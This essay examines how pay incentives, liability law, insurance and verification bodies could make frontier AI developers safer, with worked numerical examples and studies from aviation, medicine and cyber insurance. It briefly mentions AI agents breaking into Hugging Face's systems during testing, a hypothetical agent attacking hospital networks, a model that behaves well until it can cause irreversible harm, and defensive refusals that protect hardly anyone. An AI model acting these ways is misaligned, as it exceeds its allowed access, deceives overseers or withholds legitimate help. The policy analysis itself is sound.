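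An ordinary safety bonus would be tiny compared with the value of the Anthropic shares Amodei plans to keep. If the company offered him a hypothetical $10 million for meeting safety targets, a fall of about 20 cents, or 0.2%, in the share price would cost him as much. A bonus could matter more to a manager with few shares who decides whether the company has tested a model enough.

Mining and energy companies often tie part of executives' bonuses to injury rates. Injuries happen often enough that a manager can see within a year whether precautions are working, but disasters are too rare for that. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company faces a 2% chance of disaster each year and a manager's shortcut doubles it to 4%. If only a disaster cancels the manager's $10 million bonus, the shortcut lowers the chance of receiving it from 98% to 96%, an average loss of $200,000. If the bonus instead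 requires five years without a disaster, taking the shortcut every year raises the average loss to about $890,000. This is why a bonus for avoiding catastrophes should pay out late.

A bonus for having few reported incidents gives managers a reason not to look for incidents, just as the prospect of angry customers can. The same problem affects research on injury bonuses, because a fall in recorded injuries might mean only that managers had stopped reporting them. A fair study would compare mines whose owners adopted such a bonus with similar mines whose owners did not, and would check the companies' injury reports against hospital or insurance records.

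Microsoft chose a target that is easier to check when it said in May 2024 that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress toward its security plans and milestones. A month earlier, a US government review had criticised its security after hackers broke into its systems in 2023. An auditor can see whether engineers finished a planned repair. But managers may choose milestones they expect to meet, and a company can meet all of them and still suffer a break-in. An AI developer could similarly tie leaders' pay to completing dangerous-capability tests before a release. Someone other than those leaders would have to judge the tests, and at Anthropic the directors chosen by the Trust could do it.

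Competition for staff can also reward safety. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Still, researchers can judge safety work better than most customers can, and they are hard to replace.

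### Do the companies slow down only when pushed?

Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The company's training delay supports this claim. He says no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic did not wait for every rival to slow down. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the day before Amodei announced the delay.

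Sceptics can point to the promise that Anthropic dropped in February and to an earlier pledge to slow down, which Tech Trenches says applied only if every rival did the same. Anthropic could also easily afford the delay, which came days after it had raised $81 billion from investors. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training, so Anthropic gave up less of its competitive position than if it had moved first. The break-ins disclosed over the summer may also have influenced the delay, even though there was no specific trigger.

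OpenAI's August and September pauses fit the sceptical reading better, because each followed a failure. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more to its credit, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over a problem found in internal tests. Without OpenAI's internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted for the public's sake or because it expected another breach to hurt the company more than the delay would.

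I find the first reading more convincing for short delays by companies with plenty of cash, and the second more convincing for promises that would bind them later.

These delays don't show that the legal structures work, because a chief executive can order a pause without those structures. Better evidence would be if OpenAI's safety committee vetoed a profitable release, or the Trust's directors stopped something Anthropic's founders wanted, and the decision survived objections from staff and investors. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the decision was reversed within a week.

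## Does making companies pay for harm change what they build?

The safety powers inside OpenAI and Anthropic work only if the people who hold them choose to use them. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, does not depend on that choice, because an injured person can sue a company whatever its managers think about safety. Liability can also protect people whom customers and investors tend to ignore. For example, the owner of a hacked computer system may have a claim against a developer even if they never bought anything from it.

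In the model from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a company spends x on care to reduce p(x), the chance of an accident that causes harm L. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, which is lowest when −p′(x)L = 1. At that point, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm, and any further dollar prevents less. A company that has to pay for all the harm faces the same total cost as society, so it chooses the same level of care without an official telling it which precautions to take.

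### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have.

The hypothetical developer described earlier can run a $50 million test that cuts expected harm from $80 million to $20 million. If it is strictly liable for all the harm, the test reduces its expected damages by $60 million, so it runs the test. Under negligence, if courts regard the test as part of reasonable care, a developer that runs it owes no damages even if harm occurs, so the test reduces its expected damages by the full $80 million. Negligence gives the stronger incentive, but only for precautions that a court would recognise.

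The difficulty of defining reasonable care seriously limits negligence law for AI. A court judging a surgeon can look at what other surgeons do, but frontier developers have a much shorter record of common practice, and they built it while racing one another. If courts treat industry custom as reasonable care, a developer that matches its rivals' hurried testing owes nothing. If courts can't work out what a careful developer would have done, victims will often lose, because they have to prove carelessness. Negligence law also has little effect on whether a developer trains or releases a model, because a developer that takes the required care doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

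Under strict liability, a court has to establish only that the model caused the harm and how large the harm was, so it does not have to decide what careful AI development is. The developer, which knows most about its own model, decides which precautions are worth paying for. US law already applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and likens frontier AI development to them. The drawback is that developers would also pay for accidents that no sensible precaution could have prevented. If a model brings large benefits to people who never pay for it, strict liability could lead its developer to release too little.

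### When the harm is larger than the company

Shavell describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility treats an accident as costing $100 million, since other people bear the rest. A frontier developer could likewise be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it causes, if the harm were large enough.

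Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion harm from 0.5% to 0.1% (these figures are invented). It saves society 0.4% of $5 trillion, or $20 billion on average, twice its cost. Under strict liability, a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it only 0.4% of $1 trillion, or $4 billion, and it declines to buy the safeguard. The developer would have to be worth $2.5 trillion to break even on it.

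A negligence rule narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If courts would count the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that buys it avoids all liability. That saves the developer 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, which is half the safeguard's price. The developer would need to be worth $2 trillion to break even. Shavell proves more generally that companies start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability.

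*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that this ranking can reverse when precautions cost money, as they do in AI. Such costs matter partly because a company can't lose in court what it has already spent on precautions. In this example the effect is tiny, since spending the $10 billion before any disaster spares the developer only 0.1% of it, or $10 million.

A developer's limited wealth also distorts its decision to release the model. Suppose the model would earn the developer $12 billion and benefit nobody else. Without the safeguard, the developer expects to pay $5 billion for harm, so it expects to gain $7 billion from release. But the expected cost to society is $25 billion without the safeguard and $15 billion with it, including the cost of the safeguard itself. Both figures exceed the $12 billion benefit, so in this example the model should not be released at all.

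Even the $4 billion overstates what lawsuits add. Much of a developer's market value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe might destroy by driving away customers, even if nobody sued. But the largest developers can pay for ordinary disasters, so they may not be judgment-proof for them. Anthropic had roughly $237 billion after its share sales, more than three times what BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon spill.

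Oil drilling in Texas shows that companies respond to limits on what they can be made to pay for harm. In 2001 the state began requiring drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared small drillers, which could often escape such costs through bankruptcy, with large ones. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably after the change, while large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully. Many small firms cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. The comparison is persuasive because the rule changed little for companies that could already pay. No frontier developer resembles a small driller, but the study suggests that some firms had been taking risks because they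 would never have to pay the full cost of any harm.

Besides insurance, Shavell considers requiring a minimum level of assets, which would shut out small firms that could easily cover their expected harm but not the worst case. He also considers making other parties liable if they have money and some control over the injurer. For AI, that could mean a parent company. Neither remedy helps much when the harm exceeds the wealth of everybody involved. Criminal penalties could still deter managers, because they can fear prison even when their company has no assets left to lose.

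### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for some of that risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that nearly became a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages (money on top of compensation) to reflect the larger risk the developer took.

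In the safeguard example, suppose the flaw that could cause the $5 trillion catastrophe is more likely to cause a near miss, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital network and doing $500 million of damage. The chance of a near miss is 10% without the safeguard and 2% with it. The developer can pay for only $1 trillion of the catastrophe, which leaves $4 trillion that no court could collect. Without the safeguard, the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening, so the expected uncollectable harm is $20 billion. Because a near miss then has a 10% chance, punitive damages of $200 billion for each one would cost the developer the same $20 billion on average.

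The developer might also have a cheaper option, a $1 billion patch that blocks the particular route by which its agents reach hospital networks. The patch would prevent every near miss but leave the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice, including the precaution, in billions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | Cost to developer, ordinary strict liability | Cost to developer, with punitive damages | Cost to society |
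|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.05 | 25.05 | 25.05 |
| Safeguard | 11.01 | 15.01 | 15.01 |
| Patch | 6.00 | 6.00 | 26.00 |

When no patch is available, the developer's costs match society's, so it buys the safeguard, as Weil intends. The patch removes the incidents that would have led to punishment, so a developer that can use it chooses the worst option for society. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would tie the award closely to how much the catastrophic risk falls when a company reduces the smaller harm. That would stop courts from awarding huge sums for incidents with little connection to a catastrophe. But it would not by itself catch a developer that had quietly patched away the warning incidents, because there would be nothing to bring to court.

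Near misses also have to be common enough for the scheme to work. If the flaw caused one only 1% of the time without the safeguard and 0.2% with it, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the developer could not pay either. Weil says his scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. It gives little protection against a model that behaves well until it can do irreversible damage.

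The amount would also be hard to defend in court. If the judge thought the catastrophe ten times less likely, the $200 billion award would fall to $20 billion, and nobody yet knows how to measure such a probability reliably. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 400 times the compensation. Weil recognises that current law greatly limits punitive damages and wants it changed, but a legislature can't remove a constitutional limit by passing an ordinary law.

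Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare liability to a carbon price, since both make companies pay for the harm they impose on others. They reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Weil's punitive damages face some of the same difficulty because the court must still estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. But the court would make its estimate after an incident and with access to the company's records, a real advantage over a tax official guessing before release.

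A court might try this in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. The direct damage was small enough for OpenAI to pay, and the agents' behaviour may be evidence about a more dangerous failure. The obvious remedy is to isolate the test better, and the court would have to decide whether that would have made a catastrophe less likely or only prevented that break-in.

Liability would not cover every effect of a developer's choices. A company that advances the frontier of AI may cause its rivals to rush, and a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concedes that making the first company pay for the harm its rivals then do would be neither appropriate nor feasible. Liability would therefore leave much of the problem of companies racing each other unsolved.

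Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers putting others at risk. His case is convincing for harms that victims can trace to a developer and that the developer can pay for, but his opponents have the stronger case on catastrophes without frequent near misses.

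### What happened to pilots, doctors and patients

Evidence on whether liability changes behaviour comes mostly from older industries. Some of it is awkward for the theory.

By the early 1990s, lawsuits over old aircraft had led the main American makers of small planes to stop production or go bankrupt. In 1994 Congress barred suits against the manufacturers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the change as a natural experiment, following a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003 and controlling for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly it.

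Losing the right to sue reduced an aircraft's chance of having an accident in a given year by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. A second comparison, using only planes that turned 18 after the law passed, gave almost the same result. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as one would expect if the real law was responsible. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gave a figure of 13.6% from the later, published version of the paper.

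Owners retired more of the older planes, flew less at night and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans. Economists call their earlier behaviour moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay for the consequences. Part of the gain came from owners flying less rather than flying more safely.

The study deliberately holds the manufacturer's design fixed, so it cannot show whether the threat of lawsuits had made manufacturers build safer planes, though it is often cited as evidence against liability. For AI, its findings are relevant to customers who control the risk. A business that lets an agent delete files without supervision, for example, might supervise it better if it could not recover the loss from the developer. The same reasoning doesn't apply when somebody else's agent attacks a computer system, because the system's owner often could have done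 little to prevent it.

Liability can also change which products people use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this increase, and estimate that the resulting older fleet had 25% to 35% more accidents between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which were more dangerous. Similarly, if liability made commercial AI models expensive, customers could switch to open models that nobody monitors.

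Medicine offers more direct evidence on whether people who provide a service become more careful when others can sue them. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients cannot sue for malpractice if they are treated on a base but can if they are treated at a civilian hospital. Their dependents can sue in either place. The study compared these groups and also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere, using records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013.

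*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) found that patients who could not sue had about 5% lower spending on inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. Liability clearly changed what doctors did, but the researchers found no sign that the extra testing reduced deaths or readmissions. The study covered military patients, who are healthier than average and whose doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so the result may not hold for every hospital. An AI developer facing lawsuits could likewise add warnings and refusals that help its defense in court but protect hardly anyone.

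In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) find that limits on damages make at most a modest difference to the quality of care. They suggest this is because courts largely hold doctors to the customs of their own profession. Doctors seem to respond more when the law changes the standard they are held to. This supports the earlier worry about negligence in AI, where a handful of competing companies would set the custom.

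One study does find that liability made a service safer. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) examined five states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) that capped what malpractice victims could receive for pain and other non-financial losses. It compared preventable hospital injuries there with those in states that did not adopt caps over the same period, and found that injuries rose after the caps. Needleman, a researcher quoted by Medical Xpress (2022), says the most detailed research found a 16% increase. The finding concerns certain non-fatal injuries, so it does not show that more patients died.

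This result also bears on the judgment-proof problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that, in the standard theory, a legal cap on damages has the same effect on incentives as a shortage of assets, because both limit how much the injurer pays. If hospitals became less careful when the law limited their payments, a developer that can pay for only a fifth of a catastrophe may be less careful too.

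The medical studies measured different outcomes in different hospitals, so their findings do not flatly contradict one another. Together they suggest that the threat of paying damages changes behaviour, but that whether anyone becomes safer depends on what courts reward. A review in Jotwell counts nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability deters bad driving, and their results are also mixed.

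### Lawsuits over chatbots

The main AI cases so far concern harm to users, which is easier to bring to court than harm to people who never used the product. The family knows which product the victim used, and the conversations may survive as evidence.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including claims that treat the chatbot app as a defective product. Under product defect law, a company can be liable without proof of carelessness. Families in other states brought similar cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several of those families on undisclosed terms.

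The best-known case against OpenAI began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California. They argued that OpenAI had been negligent and that ChatGPT was a defective product. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and said the teenager had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits against the company followed that month, some involving adults.

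Both companies changed their products soon after families sued.

| Company | Lawsuit | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia, October 2024 | New protections for under-18s, the same week |
| Character.AI | Two Texas families, December 2024 | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers, announced within days |
| Character.AI | Further families, September 2025 | Ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, announced in October and in force in November |
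| OpenAI | Raine, August 2025 | Parental controls, announced within days and introduced in late September |

Such a fast response fits the theory, but engineers rarely design and build a new feature in a week, so the companies had probably started some of this work before they were sued. OpenAI said it had. A lawsuit may therefore have hastened the announcement of changes the company would have made anyway.

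The companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI, Character.AI and other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban, and the company mentioned questions from regulators in explaining the decision. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation and the start of a Senate inquiry, so bad publicity and political attention can also produce this kind of change.

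Character.AI's ban is the best example of a change that liability may have caused, because the company gave up part of its audience and went well beyond adding a warning message. But the ban came a year after the first suit, and after the court had refused to dismiss that suit. By then, the company could have been acting out of fear of a jury verdict or because it expected Congress to act.

Researchers could use managers' records to distinguish between these explanations, but settlements tend to keep those records out of public view. Settlements also hide the amount paid, so other developers cannot tell how much a similar failure would cost them. Researchers comparing chatbot companies that were sued with similar ones that were not would have to check whether the protections reduced harm to teenagers or mainly gave the companies evidence to show a jury.

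## Can insurers and paid auditors make developers safer?

A developer that may have to pay for harm can buy liability insurance, which shifts part of the cost to an insurer. The insurer then has a reason to make the developer more careful, but the developer has less reason of its own to be careful. Insurance makes the public safer only if the first effect outweighs the second. Insurance also depends on liability law, because a company that would owe nothing for an accident has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold raised this objection to a draft report for California, which had suggested that insurance without liability would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

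### How an insurer can regulate a company

An insurer can charge risky customers more, refuse to cover companies that lack certain precautions, inspect its customers, and pay for research that reduces claims. In the United States, fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments now usually adopt its model codes, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Car insurers fund an institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

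An insurer that prices by risk needs records of past losses, or at least a convincing model of how losses happen. If it requires precautions, it needs a standard that identifies effective ones and staff who can tell whether a customer has met it. Inspectors need access to the customer's systems and records, and the right to return. Research is profitable only if the insurer keeps enough of the savings, which is difficult when a rival can offer the same customers lower prices once they become safer.

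Insurance gives developers more reason to invest in safety when the insurer can verify what they have done. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that uses up all of it. A security control costing $6 million a year would halve that chance. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, an insurer that can verify the control would cut the annual premium from $20 million to $10 million, so the developer would save $4 million a year by buying the control.

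If the insurer can't verify the control and instead charges every developer of that size $15 million, the control no longer reduces the premium, so the developer skips it. Insurance at a flat price therefore makes an accident more likely, because an uninsured developer with enough money to pay for the accident would have bought the control to save $10 million in expected harm.

The insurer could make the developer pay the first part of any loss, but that part would have to reach $600 million before the control saved the developer as much as it cost. At $200 million, the control would save the developer only $2 million on average. It is simpler to refuse cover to any developer without the control. This works even if the insurer charges every developer the same premium, as long as the developer needs the cover and the insurer can check that the control is in place.

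### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would identify the best security practices and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this never happened. They write that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security still pays the same premium.

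They blame poor information. Many attacks go unreported, and attackers change their methods, so last year's claims are of little use in predicting next year's. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also rely more on questionnaires than on technical inspections. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts.

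Schwarcz and Wolff do not say how many insurers price this way. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues examined pricing in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, when American companies were paying about $2 billion a year for this cover. They describe surprising variation in a summary that Schneier (2017) reproduces in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. Many policies used a simple flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted the price for revenue or assets, industry and contract terms, and the more sophisticated ones also adjusted it for the security controls that customers reported in questionnaires.

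So security did affect some premiums, and the claim about revenue and industry fits many insurers but not all of them, at least at the time of that research. A discount in a price schedule may also be too small to change what a customer does. Talesh, whose book on cyber insurers draws on interviews, observation and documents, was similarly pessimistic. He found that the risk services insurers sell alongside their policies reassure customers and the public but do not improve data security.

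Insurers' profits look better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, notes that cyber insurers' losses in 2017 were only 32.4% of the premiums they earned, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses that year. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to normal. But he acknowledges that these totals are weak evidence of whether insurers priced each customer correctly. An insurer can make a steady profit from a group of careless companies if it charges the group enough, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent.

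The better reply is that insurers can demand precautions without pricing them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers, who were nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s, with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably helped, but companies that kept suffering attacks had other reasons to adopt it. Trout adds that a premium based on size at least discourages a company from deploying risky products too widely. But it would discourage a careful company just as much.

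Insurers can also reduce claims by making them harder to win. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed information about an attack, because victims could use it in court. Trout considers such legal manoeuvring the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. He favours clear and strict liability partly because it leaves insurers less to gain from lawyers and more to gain from preventing accidents.

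### Would frontier developers be different?

Trout thinks insurance could do more for frontier AI than it did for cybersecurity. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, but it did not fund the research. His article reviews studies of many kinds of insurance to find out when insurers reduce harm. Insurers work harder at this when they have a few large customers than thousands of small ones, because a detailed inspection costs less relative to the premium. They also work harder when a single accident could bankrupt them, since they can't wait to learn from claims how much to charge.

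Pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout cites, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for severe accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, tended to make them more careful. American drivers who let insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. Car insurers can measure hard braking, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a developer is managing its models safely.

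A specialist insurer may judge such things better. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to an engineering score. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, have an even better record in the studies, because the customers profit from preventing losses and can put pressure on a careless member.

Trout also asks whether frontier developers are judgment-proof, testing whether each could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most cover he thinks any company could buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but he finds it plausible that many start-ups could not, and is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. His figures date from mid-2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. After its share sales, Anthropic held cash and short-term investments worth more than eleven times the $20 billion liability.

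Even on the older figures, Trout concluded that being judgment-proof was not the problem insurance could do most to correct, and that conclusion now looks stronger for losses of this size. But his test covers only losses that insurers can pay. The hypothetical $5 trillion disaster in the discussion of liability was 250 times as large, and no developer or insurer could pay for a loss like that in full.

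He ranks several other problems higher, including the race for market share and the difficulty of profiting from safety research that rivals can copy. Another is that developers share a reputation, so a serious AI accident could damage those that had done nothing wrong. Each therefore has an interest in policing the others. American nuclear companies realised after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They set up an institute that inspects plants, and a mutual insurer that requires its customers to join the institute and uses the inspections when setting premiums.

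Critics can point out that Three Mile Island had liability insurance when the accident happened. Trout takes this as a reason to prefer mutuals to insurers owned by outside investors. But the operators formed their mutual after a frightening accident and under a federal regulator that could revoke their licences, so the mutual deserves only part of the credit for what followed.

Trout's last main concern is overconfidence. If several developers estimate the danger of releasing a powerful model, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release first, and that estimate is also the most likely to be too low. An insurer doesn't share in the profits from a release but would have to pay for a mistake, so it has good reason to question the developer's optimism.

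### What developers could buy in 2026

Most insurance that covers AI does so unintentionally, because insurers rarely mentioned AI when they wrote ordinary business policies. A malpractice policy, for example, may cover a doctor's use of AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that this "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI.

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from policies in 2026, CSIS reports, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April, according to The Information. An approved exclusion gives an insurer the option of refusing AI claims in future policies, so the figure does not mean that 80% of businesses have lost cover. Insurers want these exclusions because they lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear that the losses could be enormous, according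 to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

Insurers also fear that many customers could claim at once. Thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could affect all of them. If a thousand businesses each had a hypothetical $25 million of cover and a single failure led them all to claim the full amount, insurers would owe $25 billion. Insurers usually limit such losses by spreading policies across industries and countries, but this helps little when everyone uses the same model.

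Some insurers sell AI cover and set conditions for it. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley requires customers to answer questions about how they manage AI. Start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch help insurers price AI risk, according to a post by the Institute for Law & AI. These policies resemble the private regulation that supporters want, but CSIS says they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

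Frontier developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, five times as much. CSIS says Anthropic is paying it from its own funds, though Tufts Now reports that the exact share is unclear. Both sources describe reports that AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. A company that pays its own claims keeps its full incentive to avoid them, at least while it can pay, but no insurer inspects its work.

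The exclusions will first affect the businesses that use AI. Developers' contracts often cap what they owe a customer, so a business without insurance could bear most of the loss. It might then demand a safer model or a better contract, or use less AI, which is CSIS's main worry. An exclusion that applies equally to every model gives developers no reason to make theirs safer than a rival's.

### Would compulsory insurance help?

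Developers are unlikely to voluntarily buy enough insurance against catastrophes, because a company gains little by insuring a loss it could never be made to pay in full. Trout therefore wants a law requiring them to buy it, but argues that the wrong law would achieve almost nothing.

| | Mandate Trout expects to fail | Mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and the firms that use their models | A few frontier developers |
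| What it covers | Many harms, including small product accidents | Specific catastrophes, with no exclusion for failures of critical infrastructure |
| Cover per company | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can a company insure itself through a subsidiary? | Yes | No |

Under the first mandate, large developers would insure themselves, while insurers would compete on price and wait for claims. Under the second, Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or governments could make insurers join a shared pool. The mutual or pool would probably become the only insurer in the market and have the money and incentive to study catastrophic risk.

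The premium might have little effect on the richest developers. If Anthropic paid 10% of a $2 billion coverage limit each year, a rate Trout would call exorbitant, the premium would be $200 million, or about 0.3% of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Halving the premium would not persuade a company to delay a profitable release. The insurer's main power would be to refuse cover, because the developer could not legally operate without it.

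A single insurer could then halt a frontier developer's work. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, says the system is working if a company must slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices. Trout worries more that developers might stop because no insurer will sell them coverage at all, which would be weak evidence of how safe they are.

Weil also answers the objection about missing data. Insurers covered satellites before any had a record of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. For AI, he would base premiums on what insurers can observe, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely a model is available. He would also charge extra where the risk is unclear, so developers could lower their premiums by making their models easier to evaluate.

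But an insurer that underprices a rare disaster may collect premiums for many years before it discovers its mistake. Weil accepts that the most extreme risks would barely affect premiums, because an insurer would go bankrupt before paying for them. He argues that stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both small and large harms, and gives the Hugging Face breach as an example. His argument is plausible for those precautions, but it would not hold for a fix like the hypothetical patch in the discussion of near misses, which prevented small accidents and left the catastrophe just as likely.

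### Catastrophe bonds and a government backstop

Investors could supply money that insurers cannot. In a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of it, and the lost money pays for the damage. Trout cites a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, turned to such bonds for earthquake cover. Bonds for AI disasters would guarantee that at least some money for compensation was set aside in advance, and the public could estimate the risk from their price.

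Suppose investors buy a $500 million bond and see a 2% chance each year of losing the full amount. They will want at least $10 million a year above the interest on a safe investment. If a safety test convinced them that the chance was 1%, the developer could save about $5 million a year.

The contract would have to define the disaster precisely. Scientists can measure an earthquake's strength within hours, but people might argue for years about whether an AI model caused a power grid collapse. Bondholders also don't usually inspect the companies whose risks they cover. So a bond would be more useful for compensating victims than for supervising developers, unless an independent evaluator's findings affected its price.

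For still larger losses, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop, a promise that the government will pay part of what private insurers cannot. The United States has a terrorism backstop, which caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. CSIS favours a layered system modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that law, reactor operators buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers.

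Weil likes the idea of making every frontier developer share the cost of a rival's catastrophe, because each would then have a financial interest in the others' safety. However, Trout points out that American nuclear operators had faced shared payments since 1975 but did not create an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. Payments due only after a disaster may be too remote to change behaviour, which is one reason Trout prefers a mutual insurer that collects premiums in advance.

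A backstop can also make developers less careful if they get it free. Trout suggests the government could charge each company according to its risk, but officials would then face the same pricing problem as insurers. Even $100 billion would be small compared with the losses in the worst cases. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier?

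An independent verification organisation is a private body, approved by a government, that checks AI developers against a safety standard. Supporters, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield, argue that such bodies can keep up with the technology better than a government agency can. CSIS supports them partly because an insurer that can't see how a company manages its models could rely on a verifier's report.

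In spring 2026 Connecticut passed an AI law that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. A company certified by one of them would have an advantage in court but could still lose.

The version of California's SB 813 that Weil describes went further by letting developers earn protection from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but Gizmodo reported that it was signed into law on 9 September. If the final law kept that protection, a certificate could be very valuable to a developer, and one granted by mistake could leave victims without compensation.

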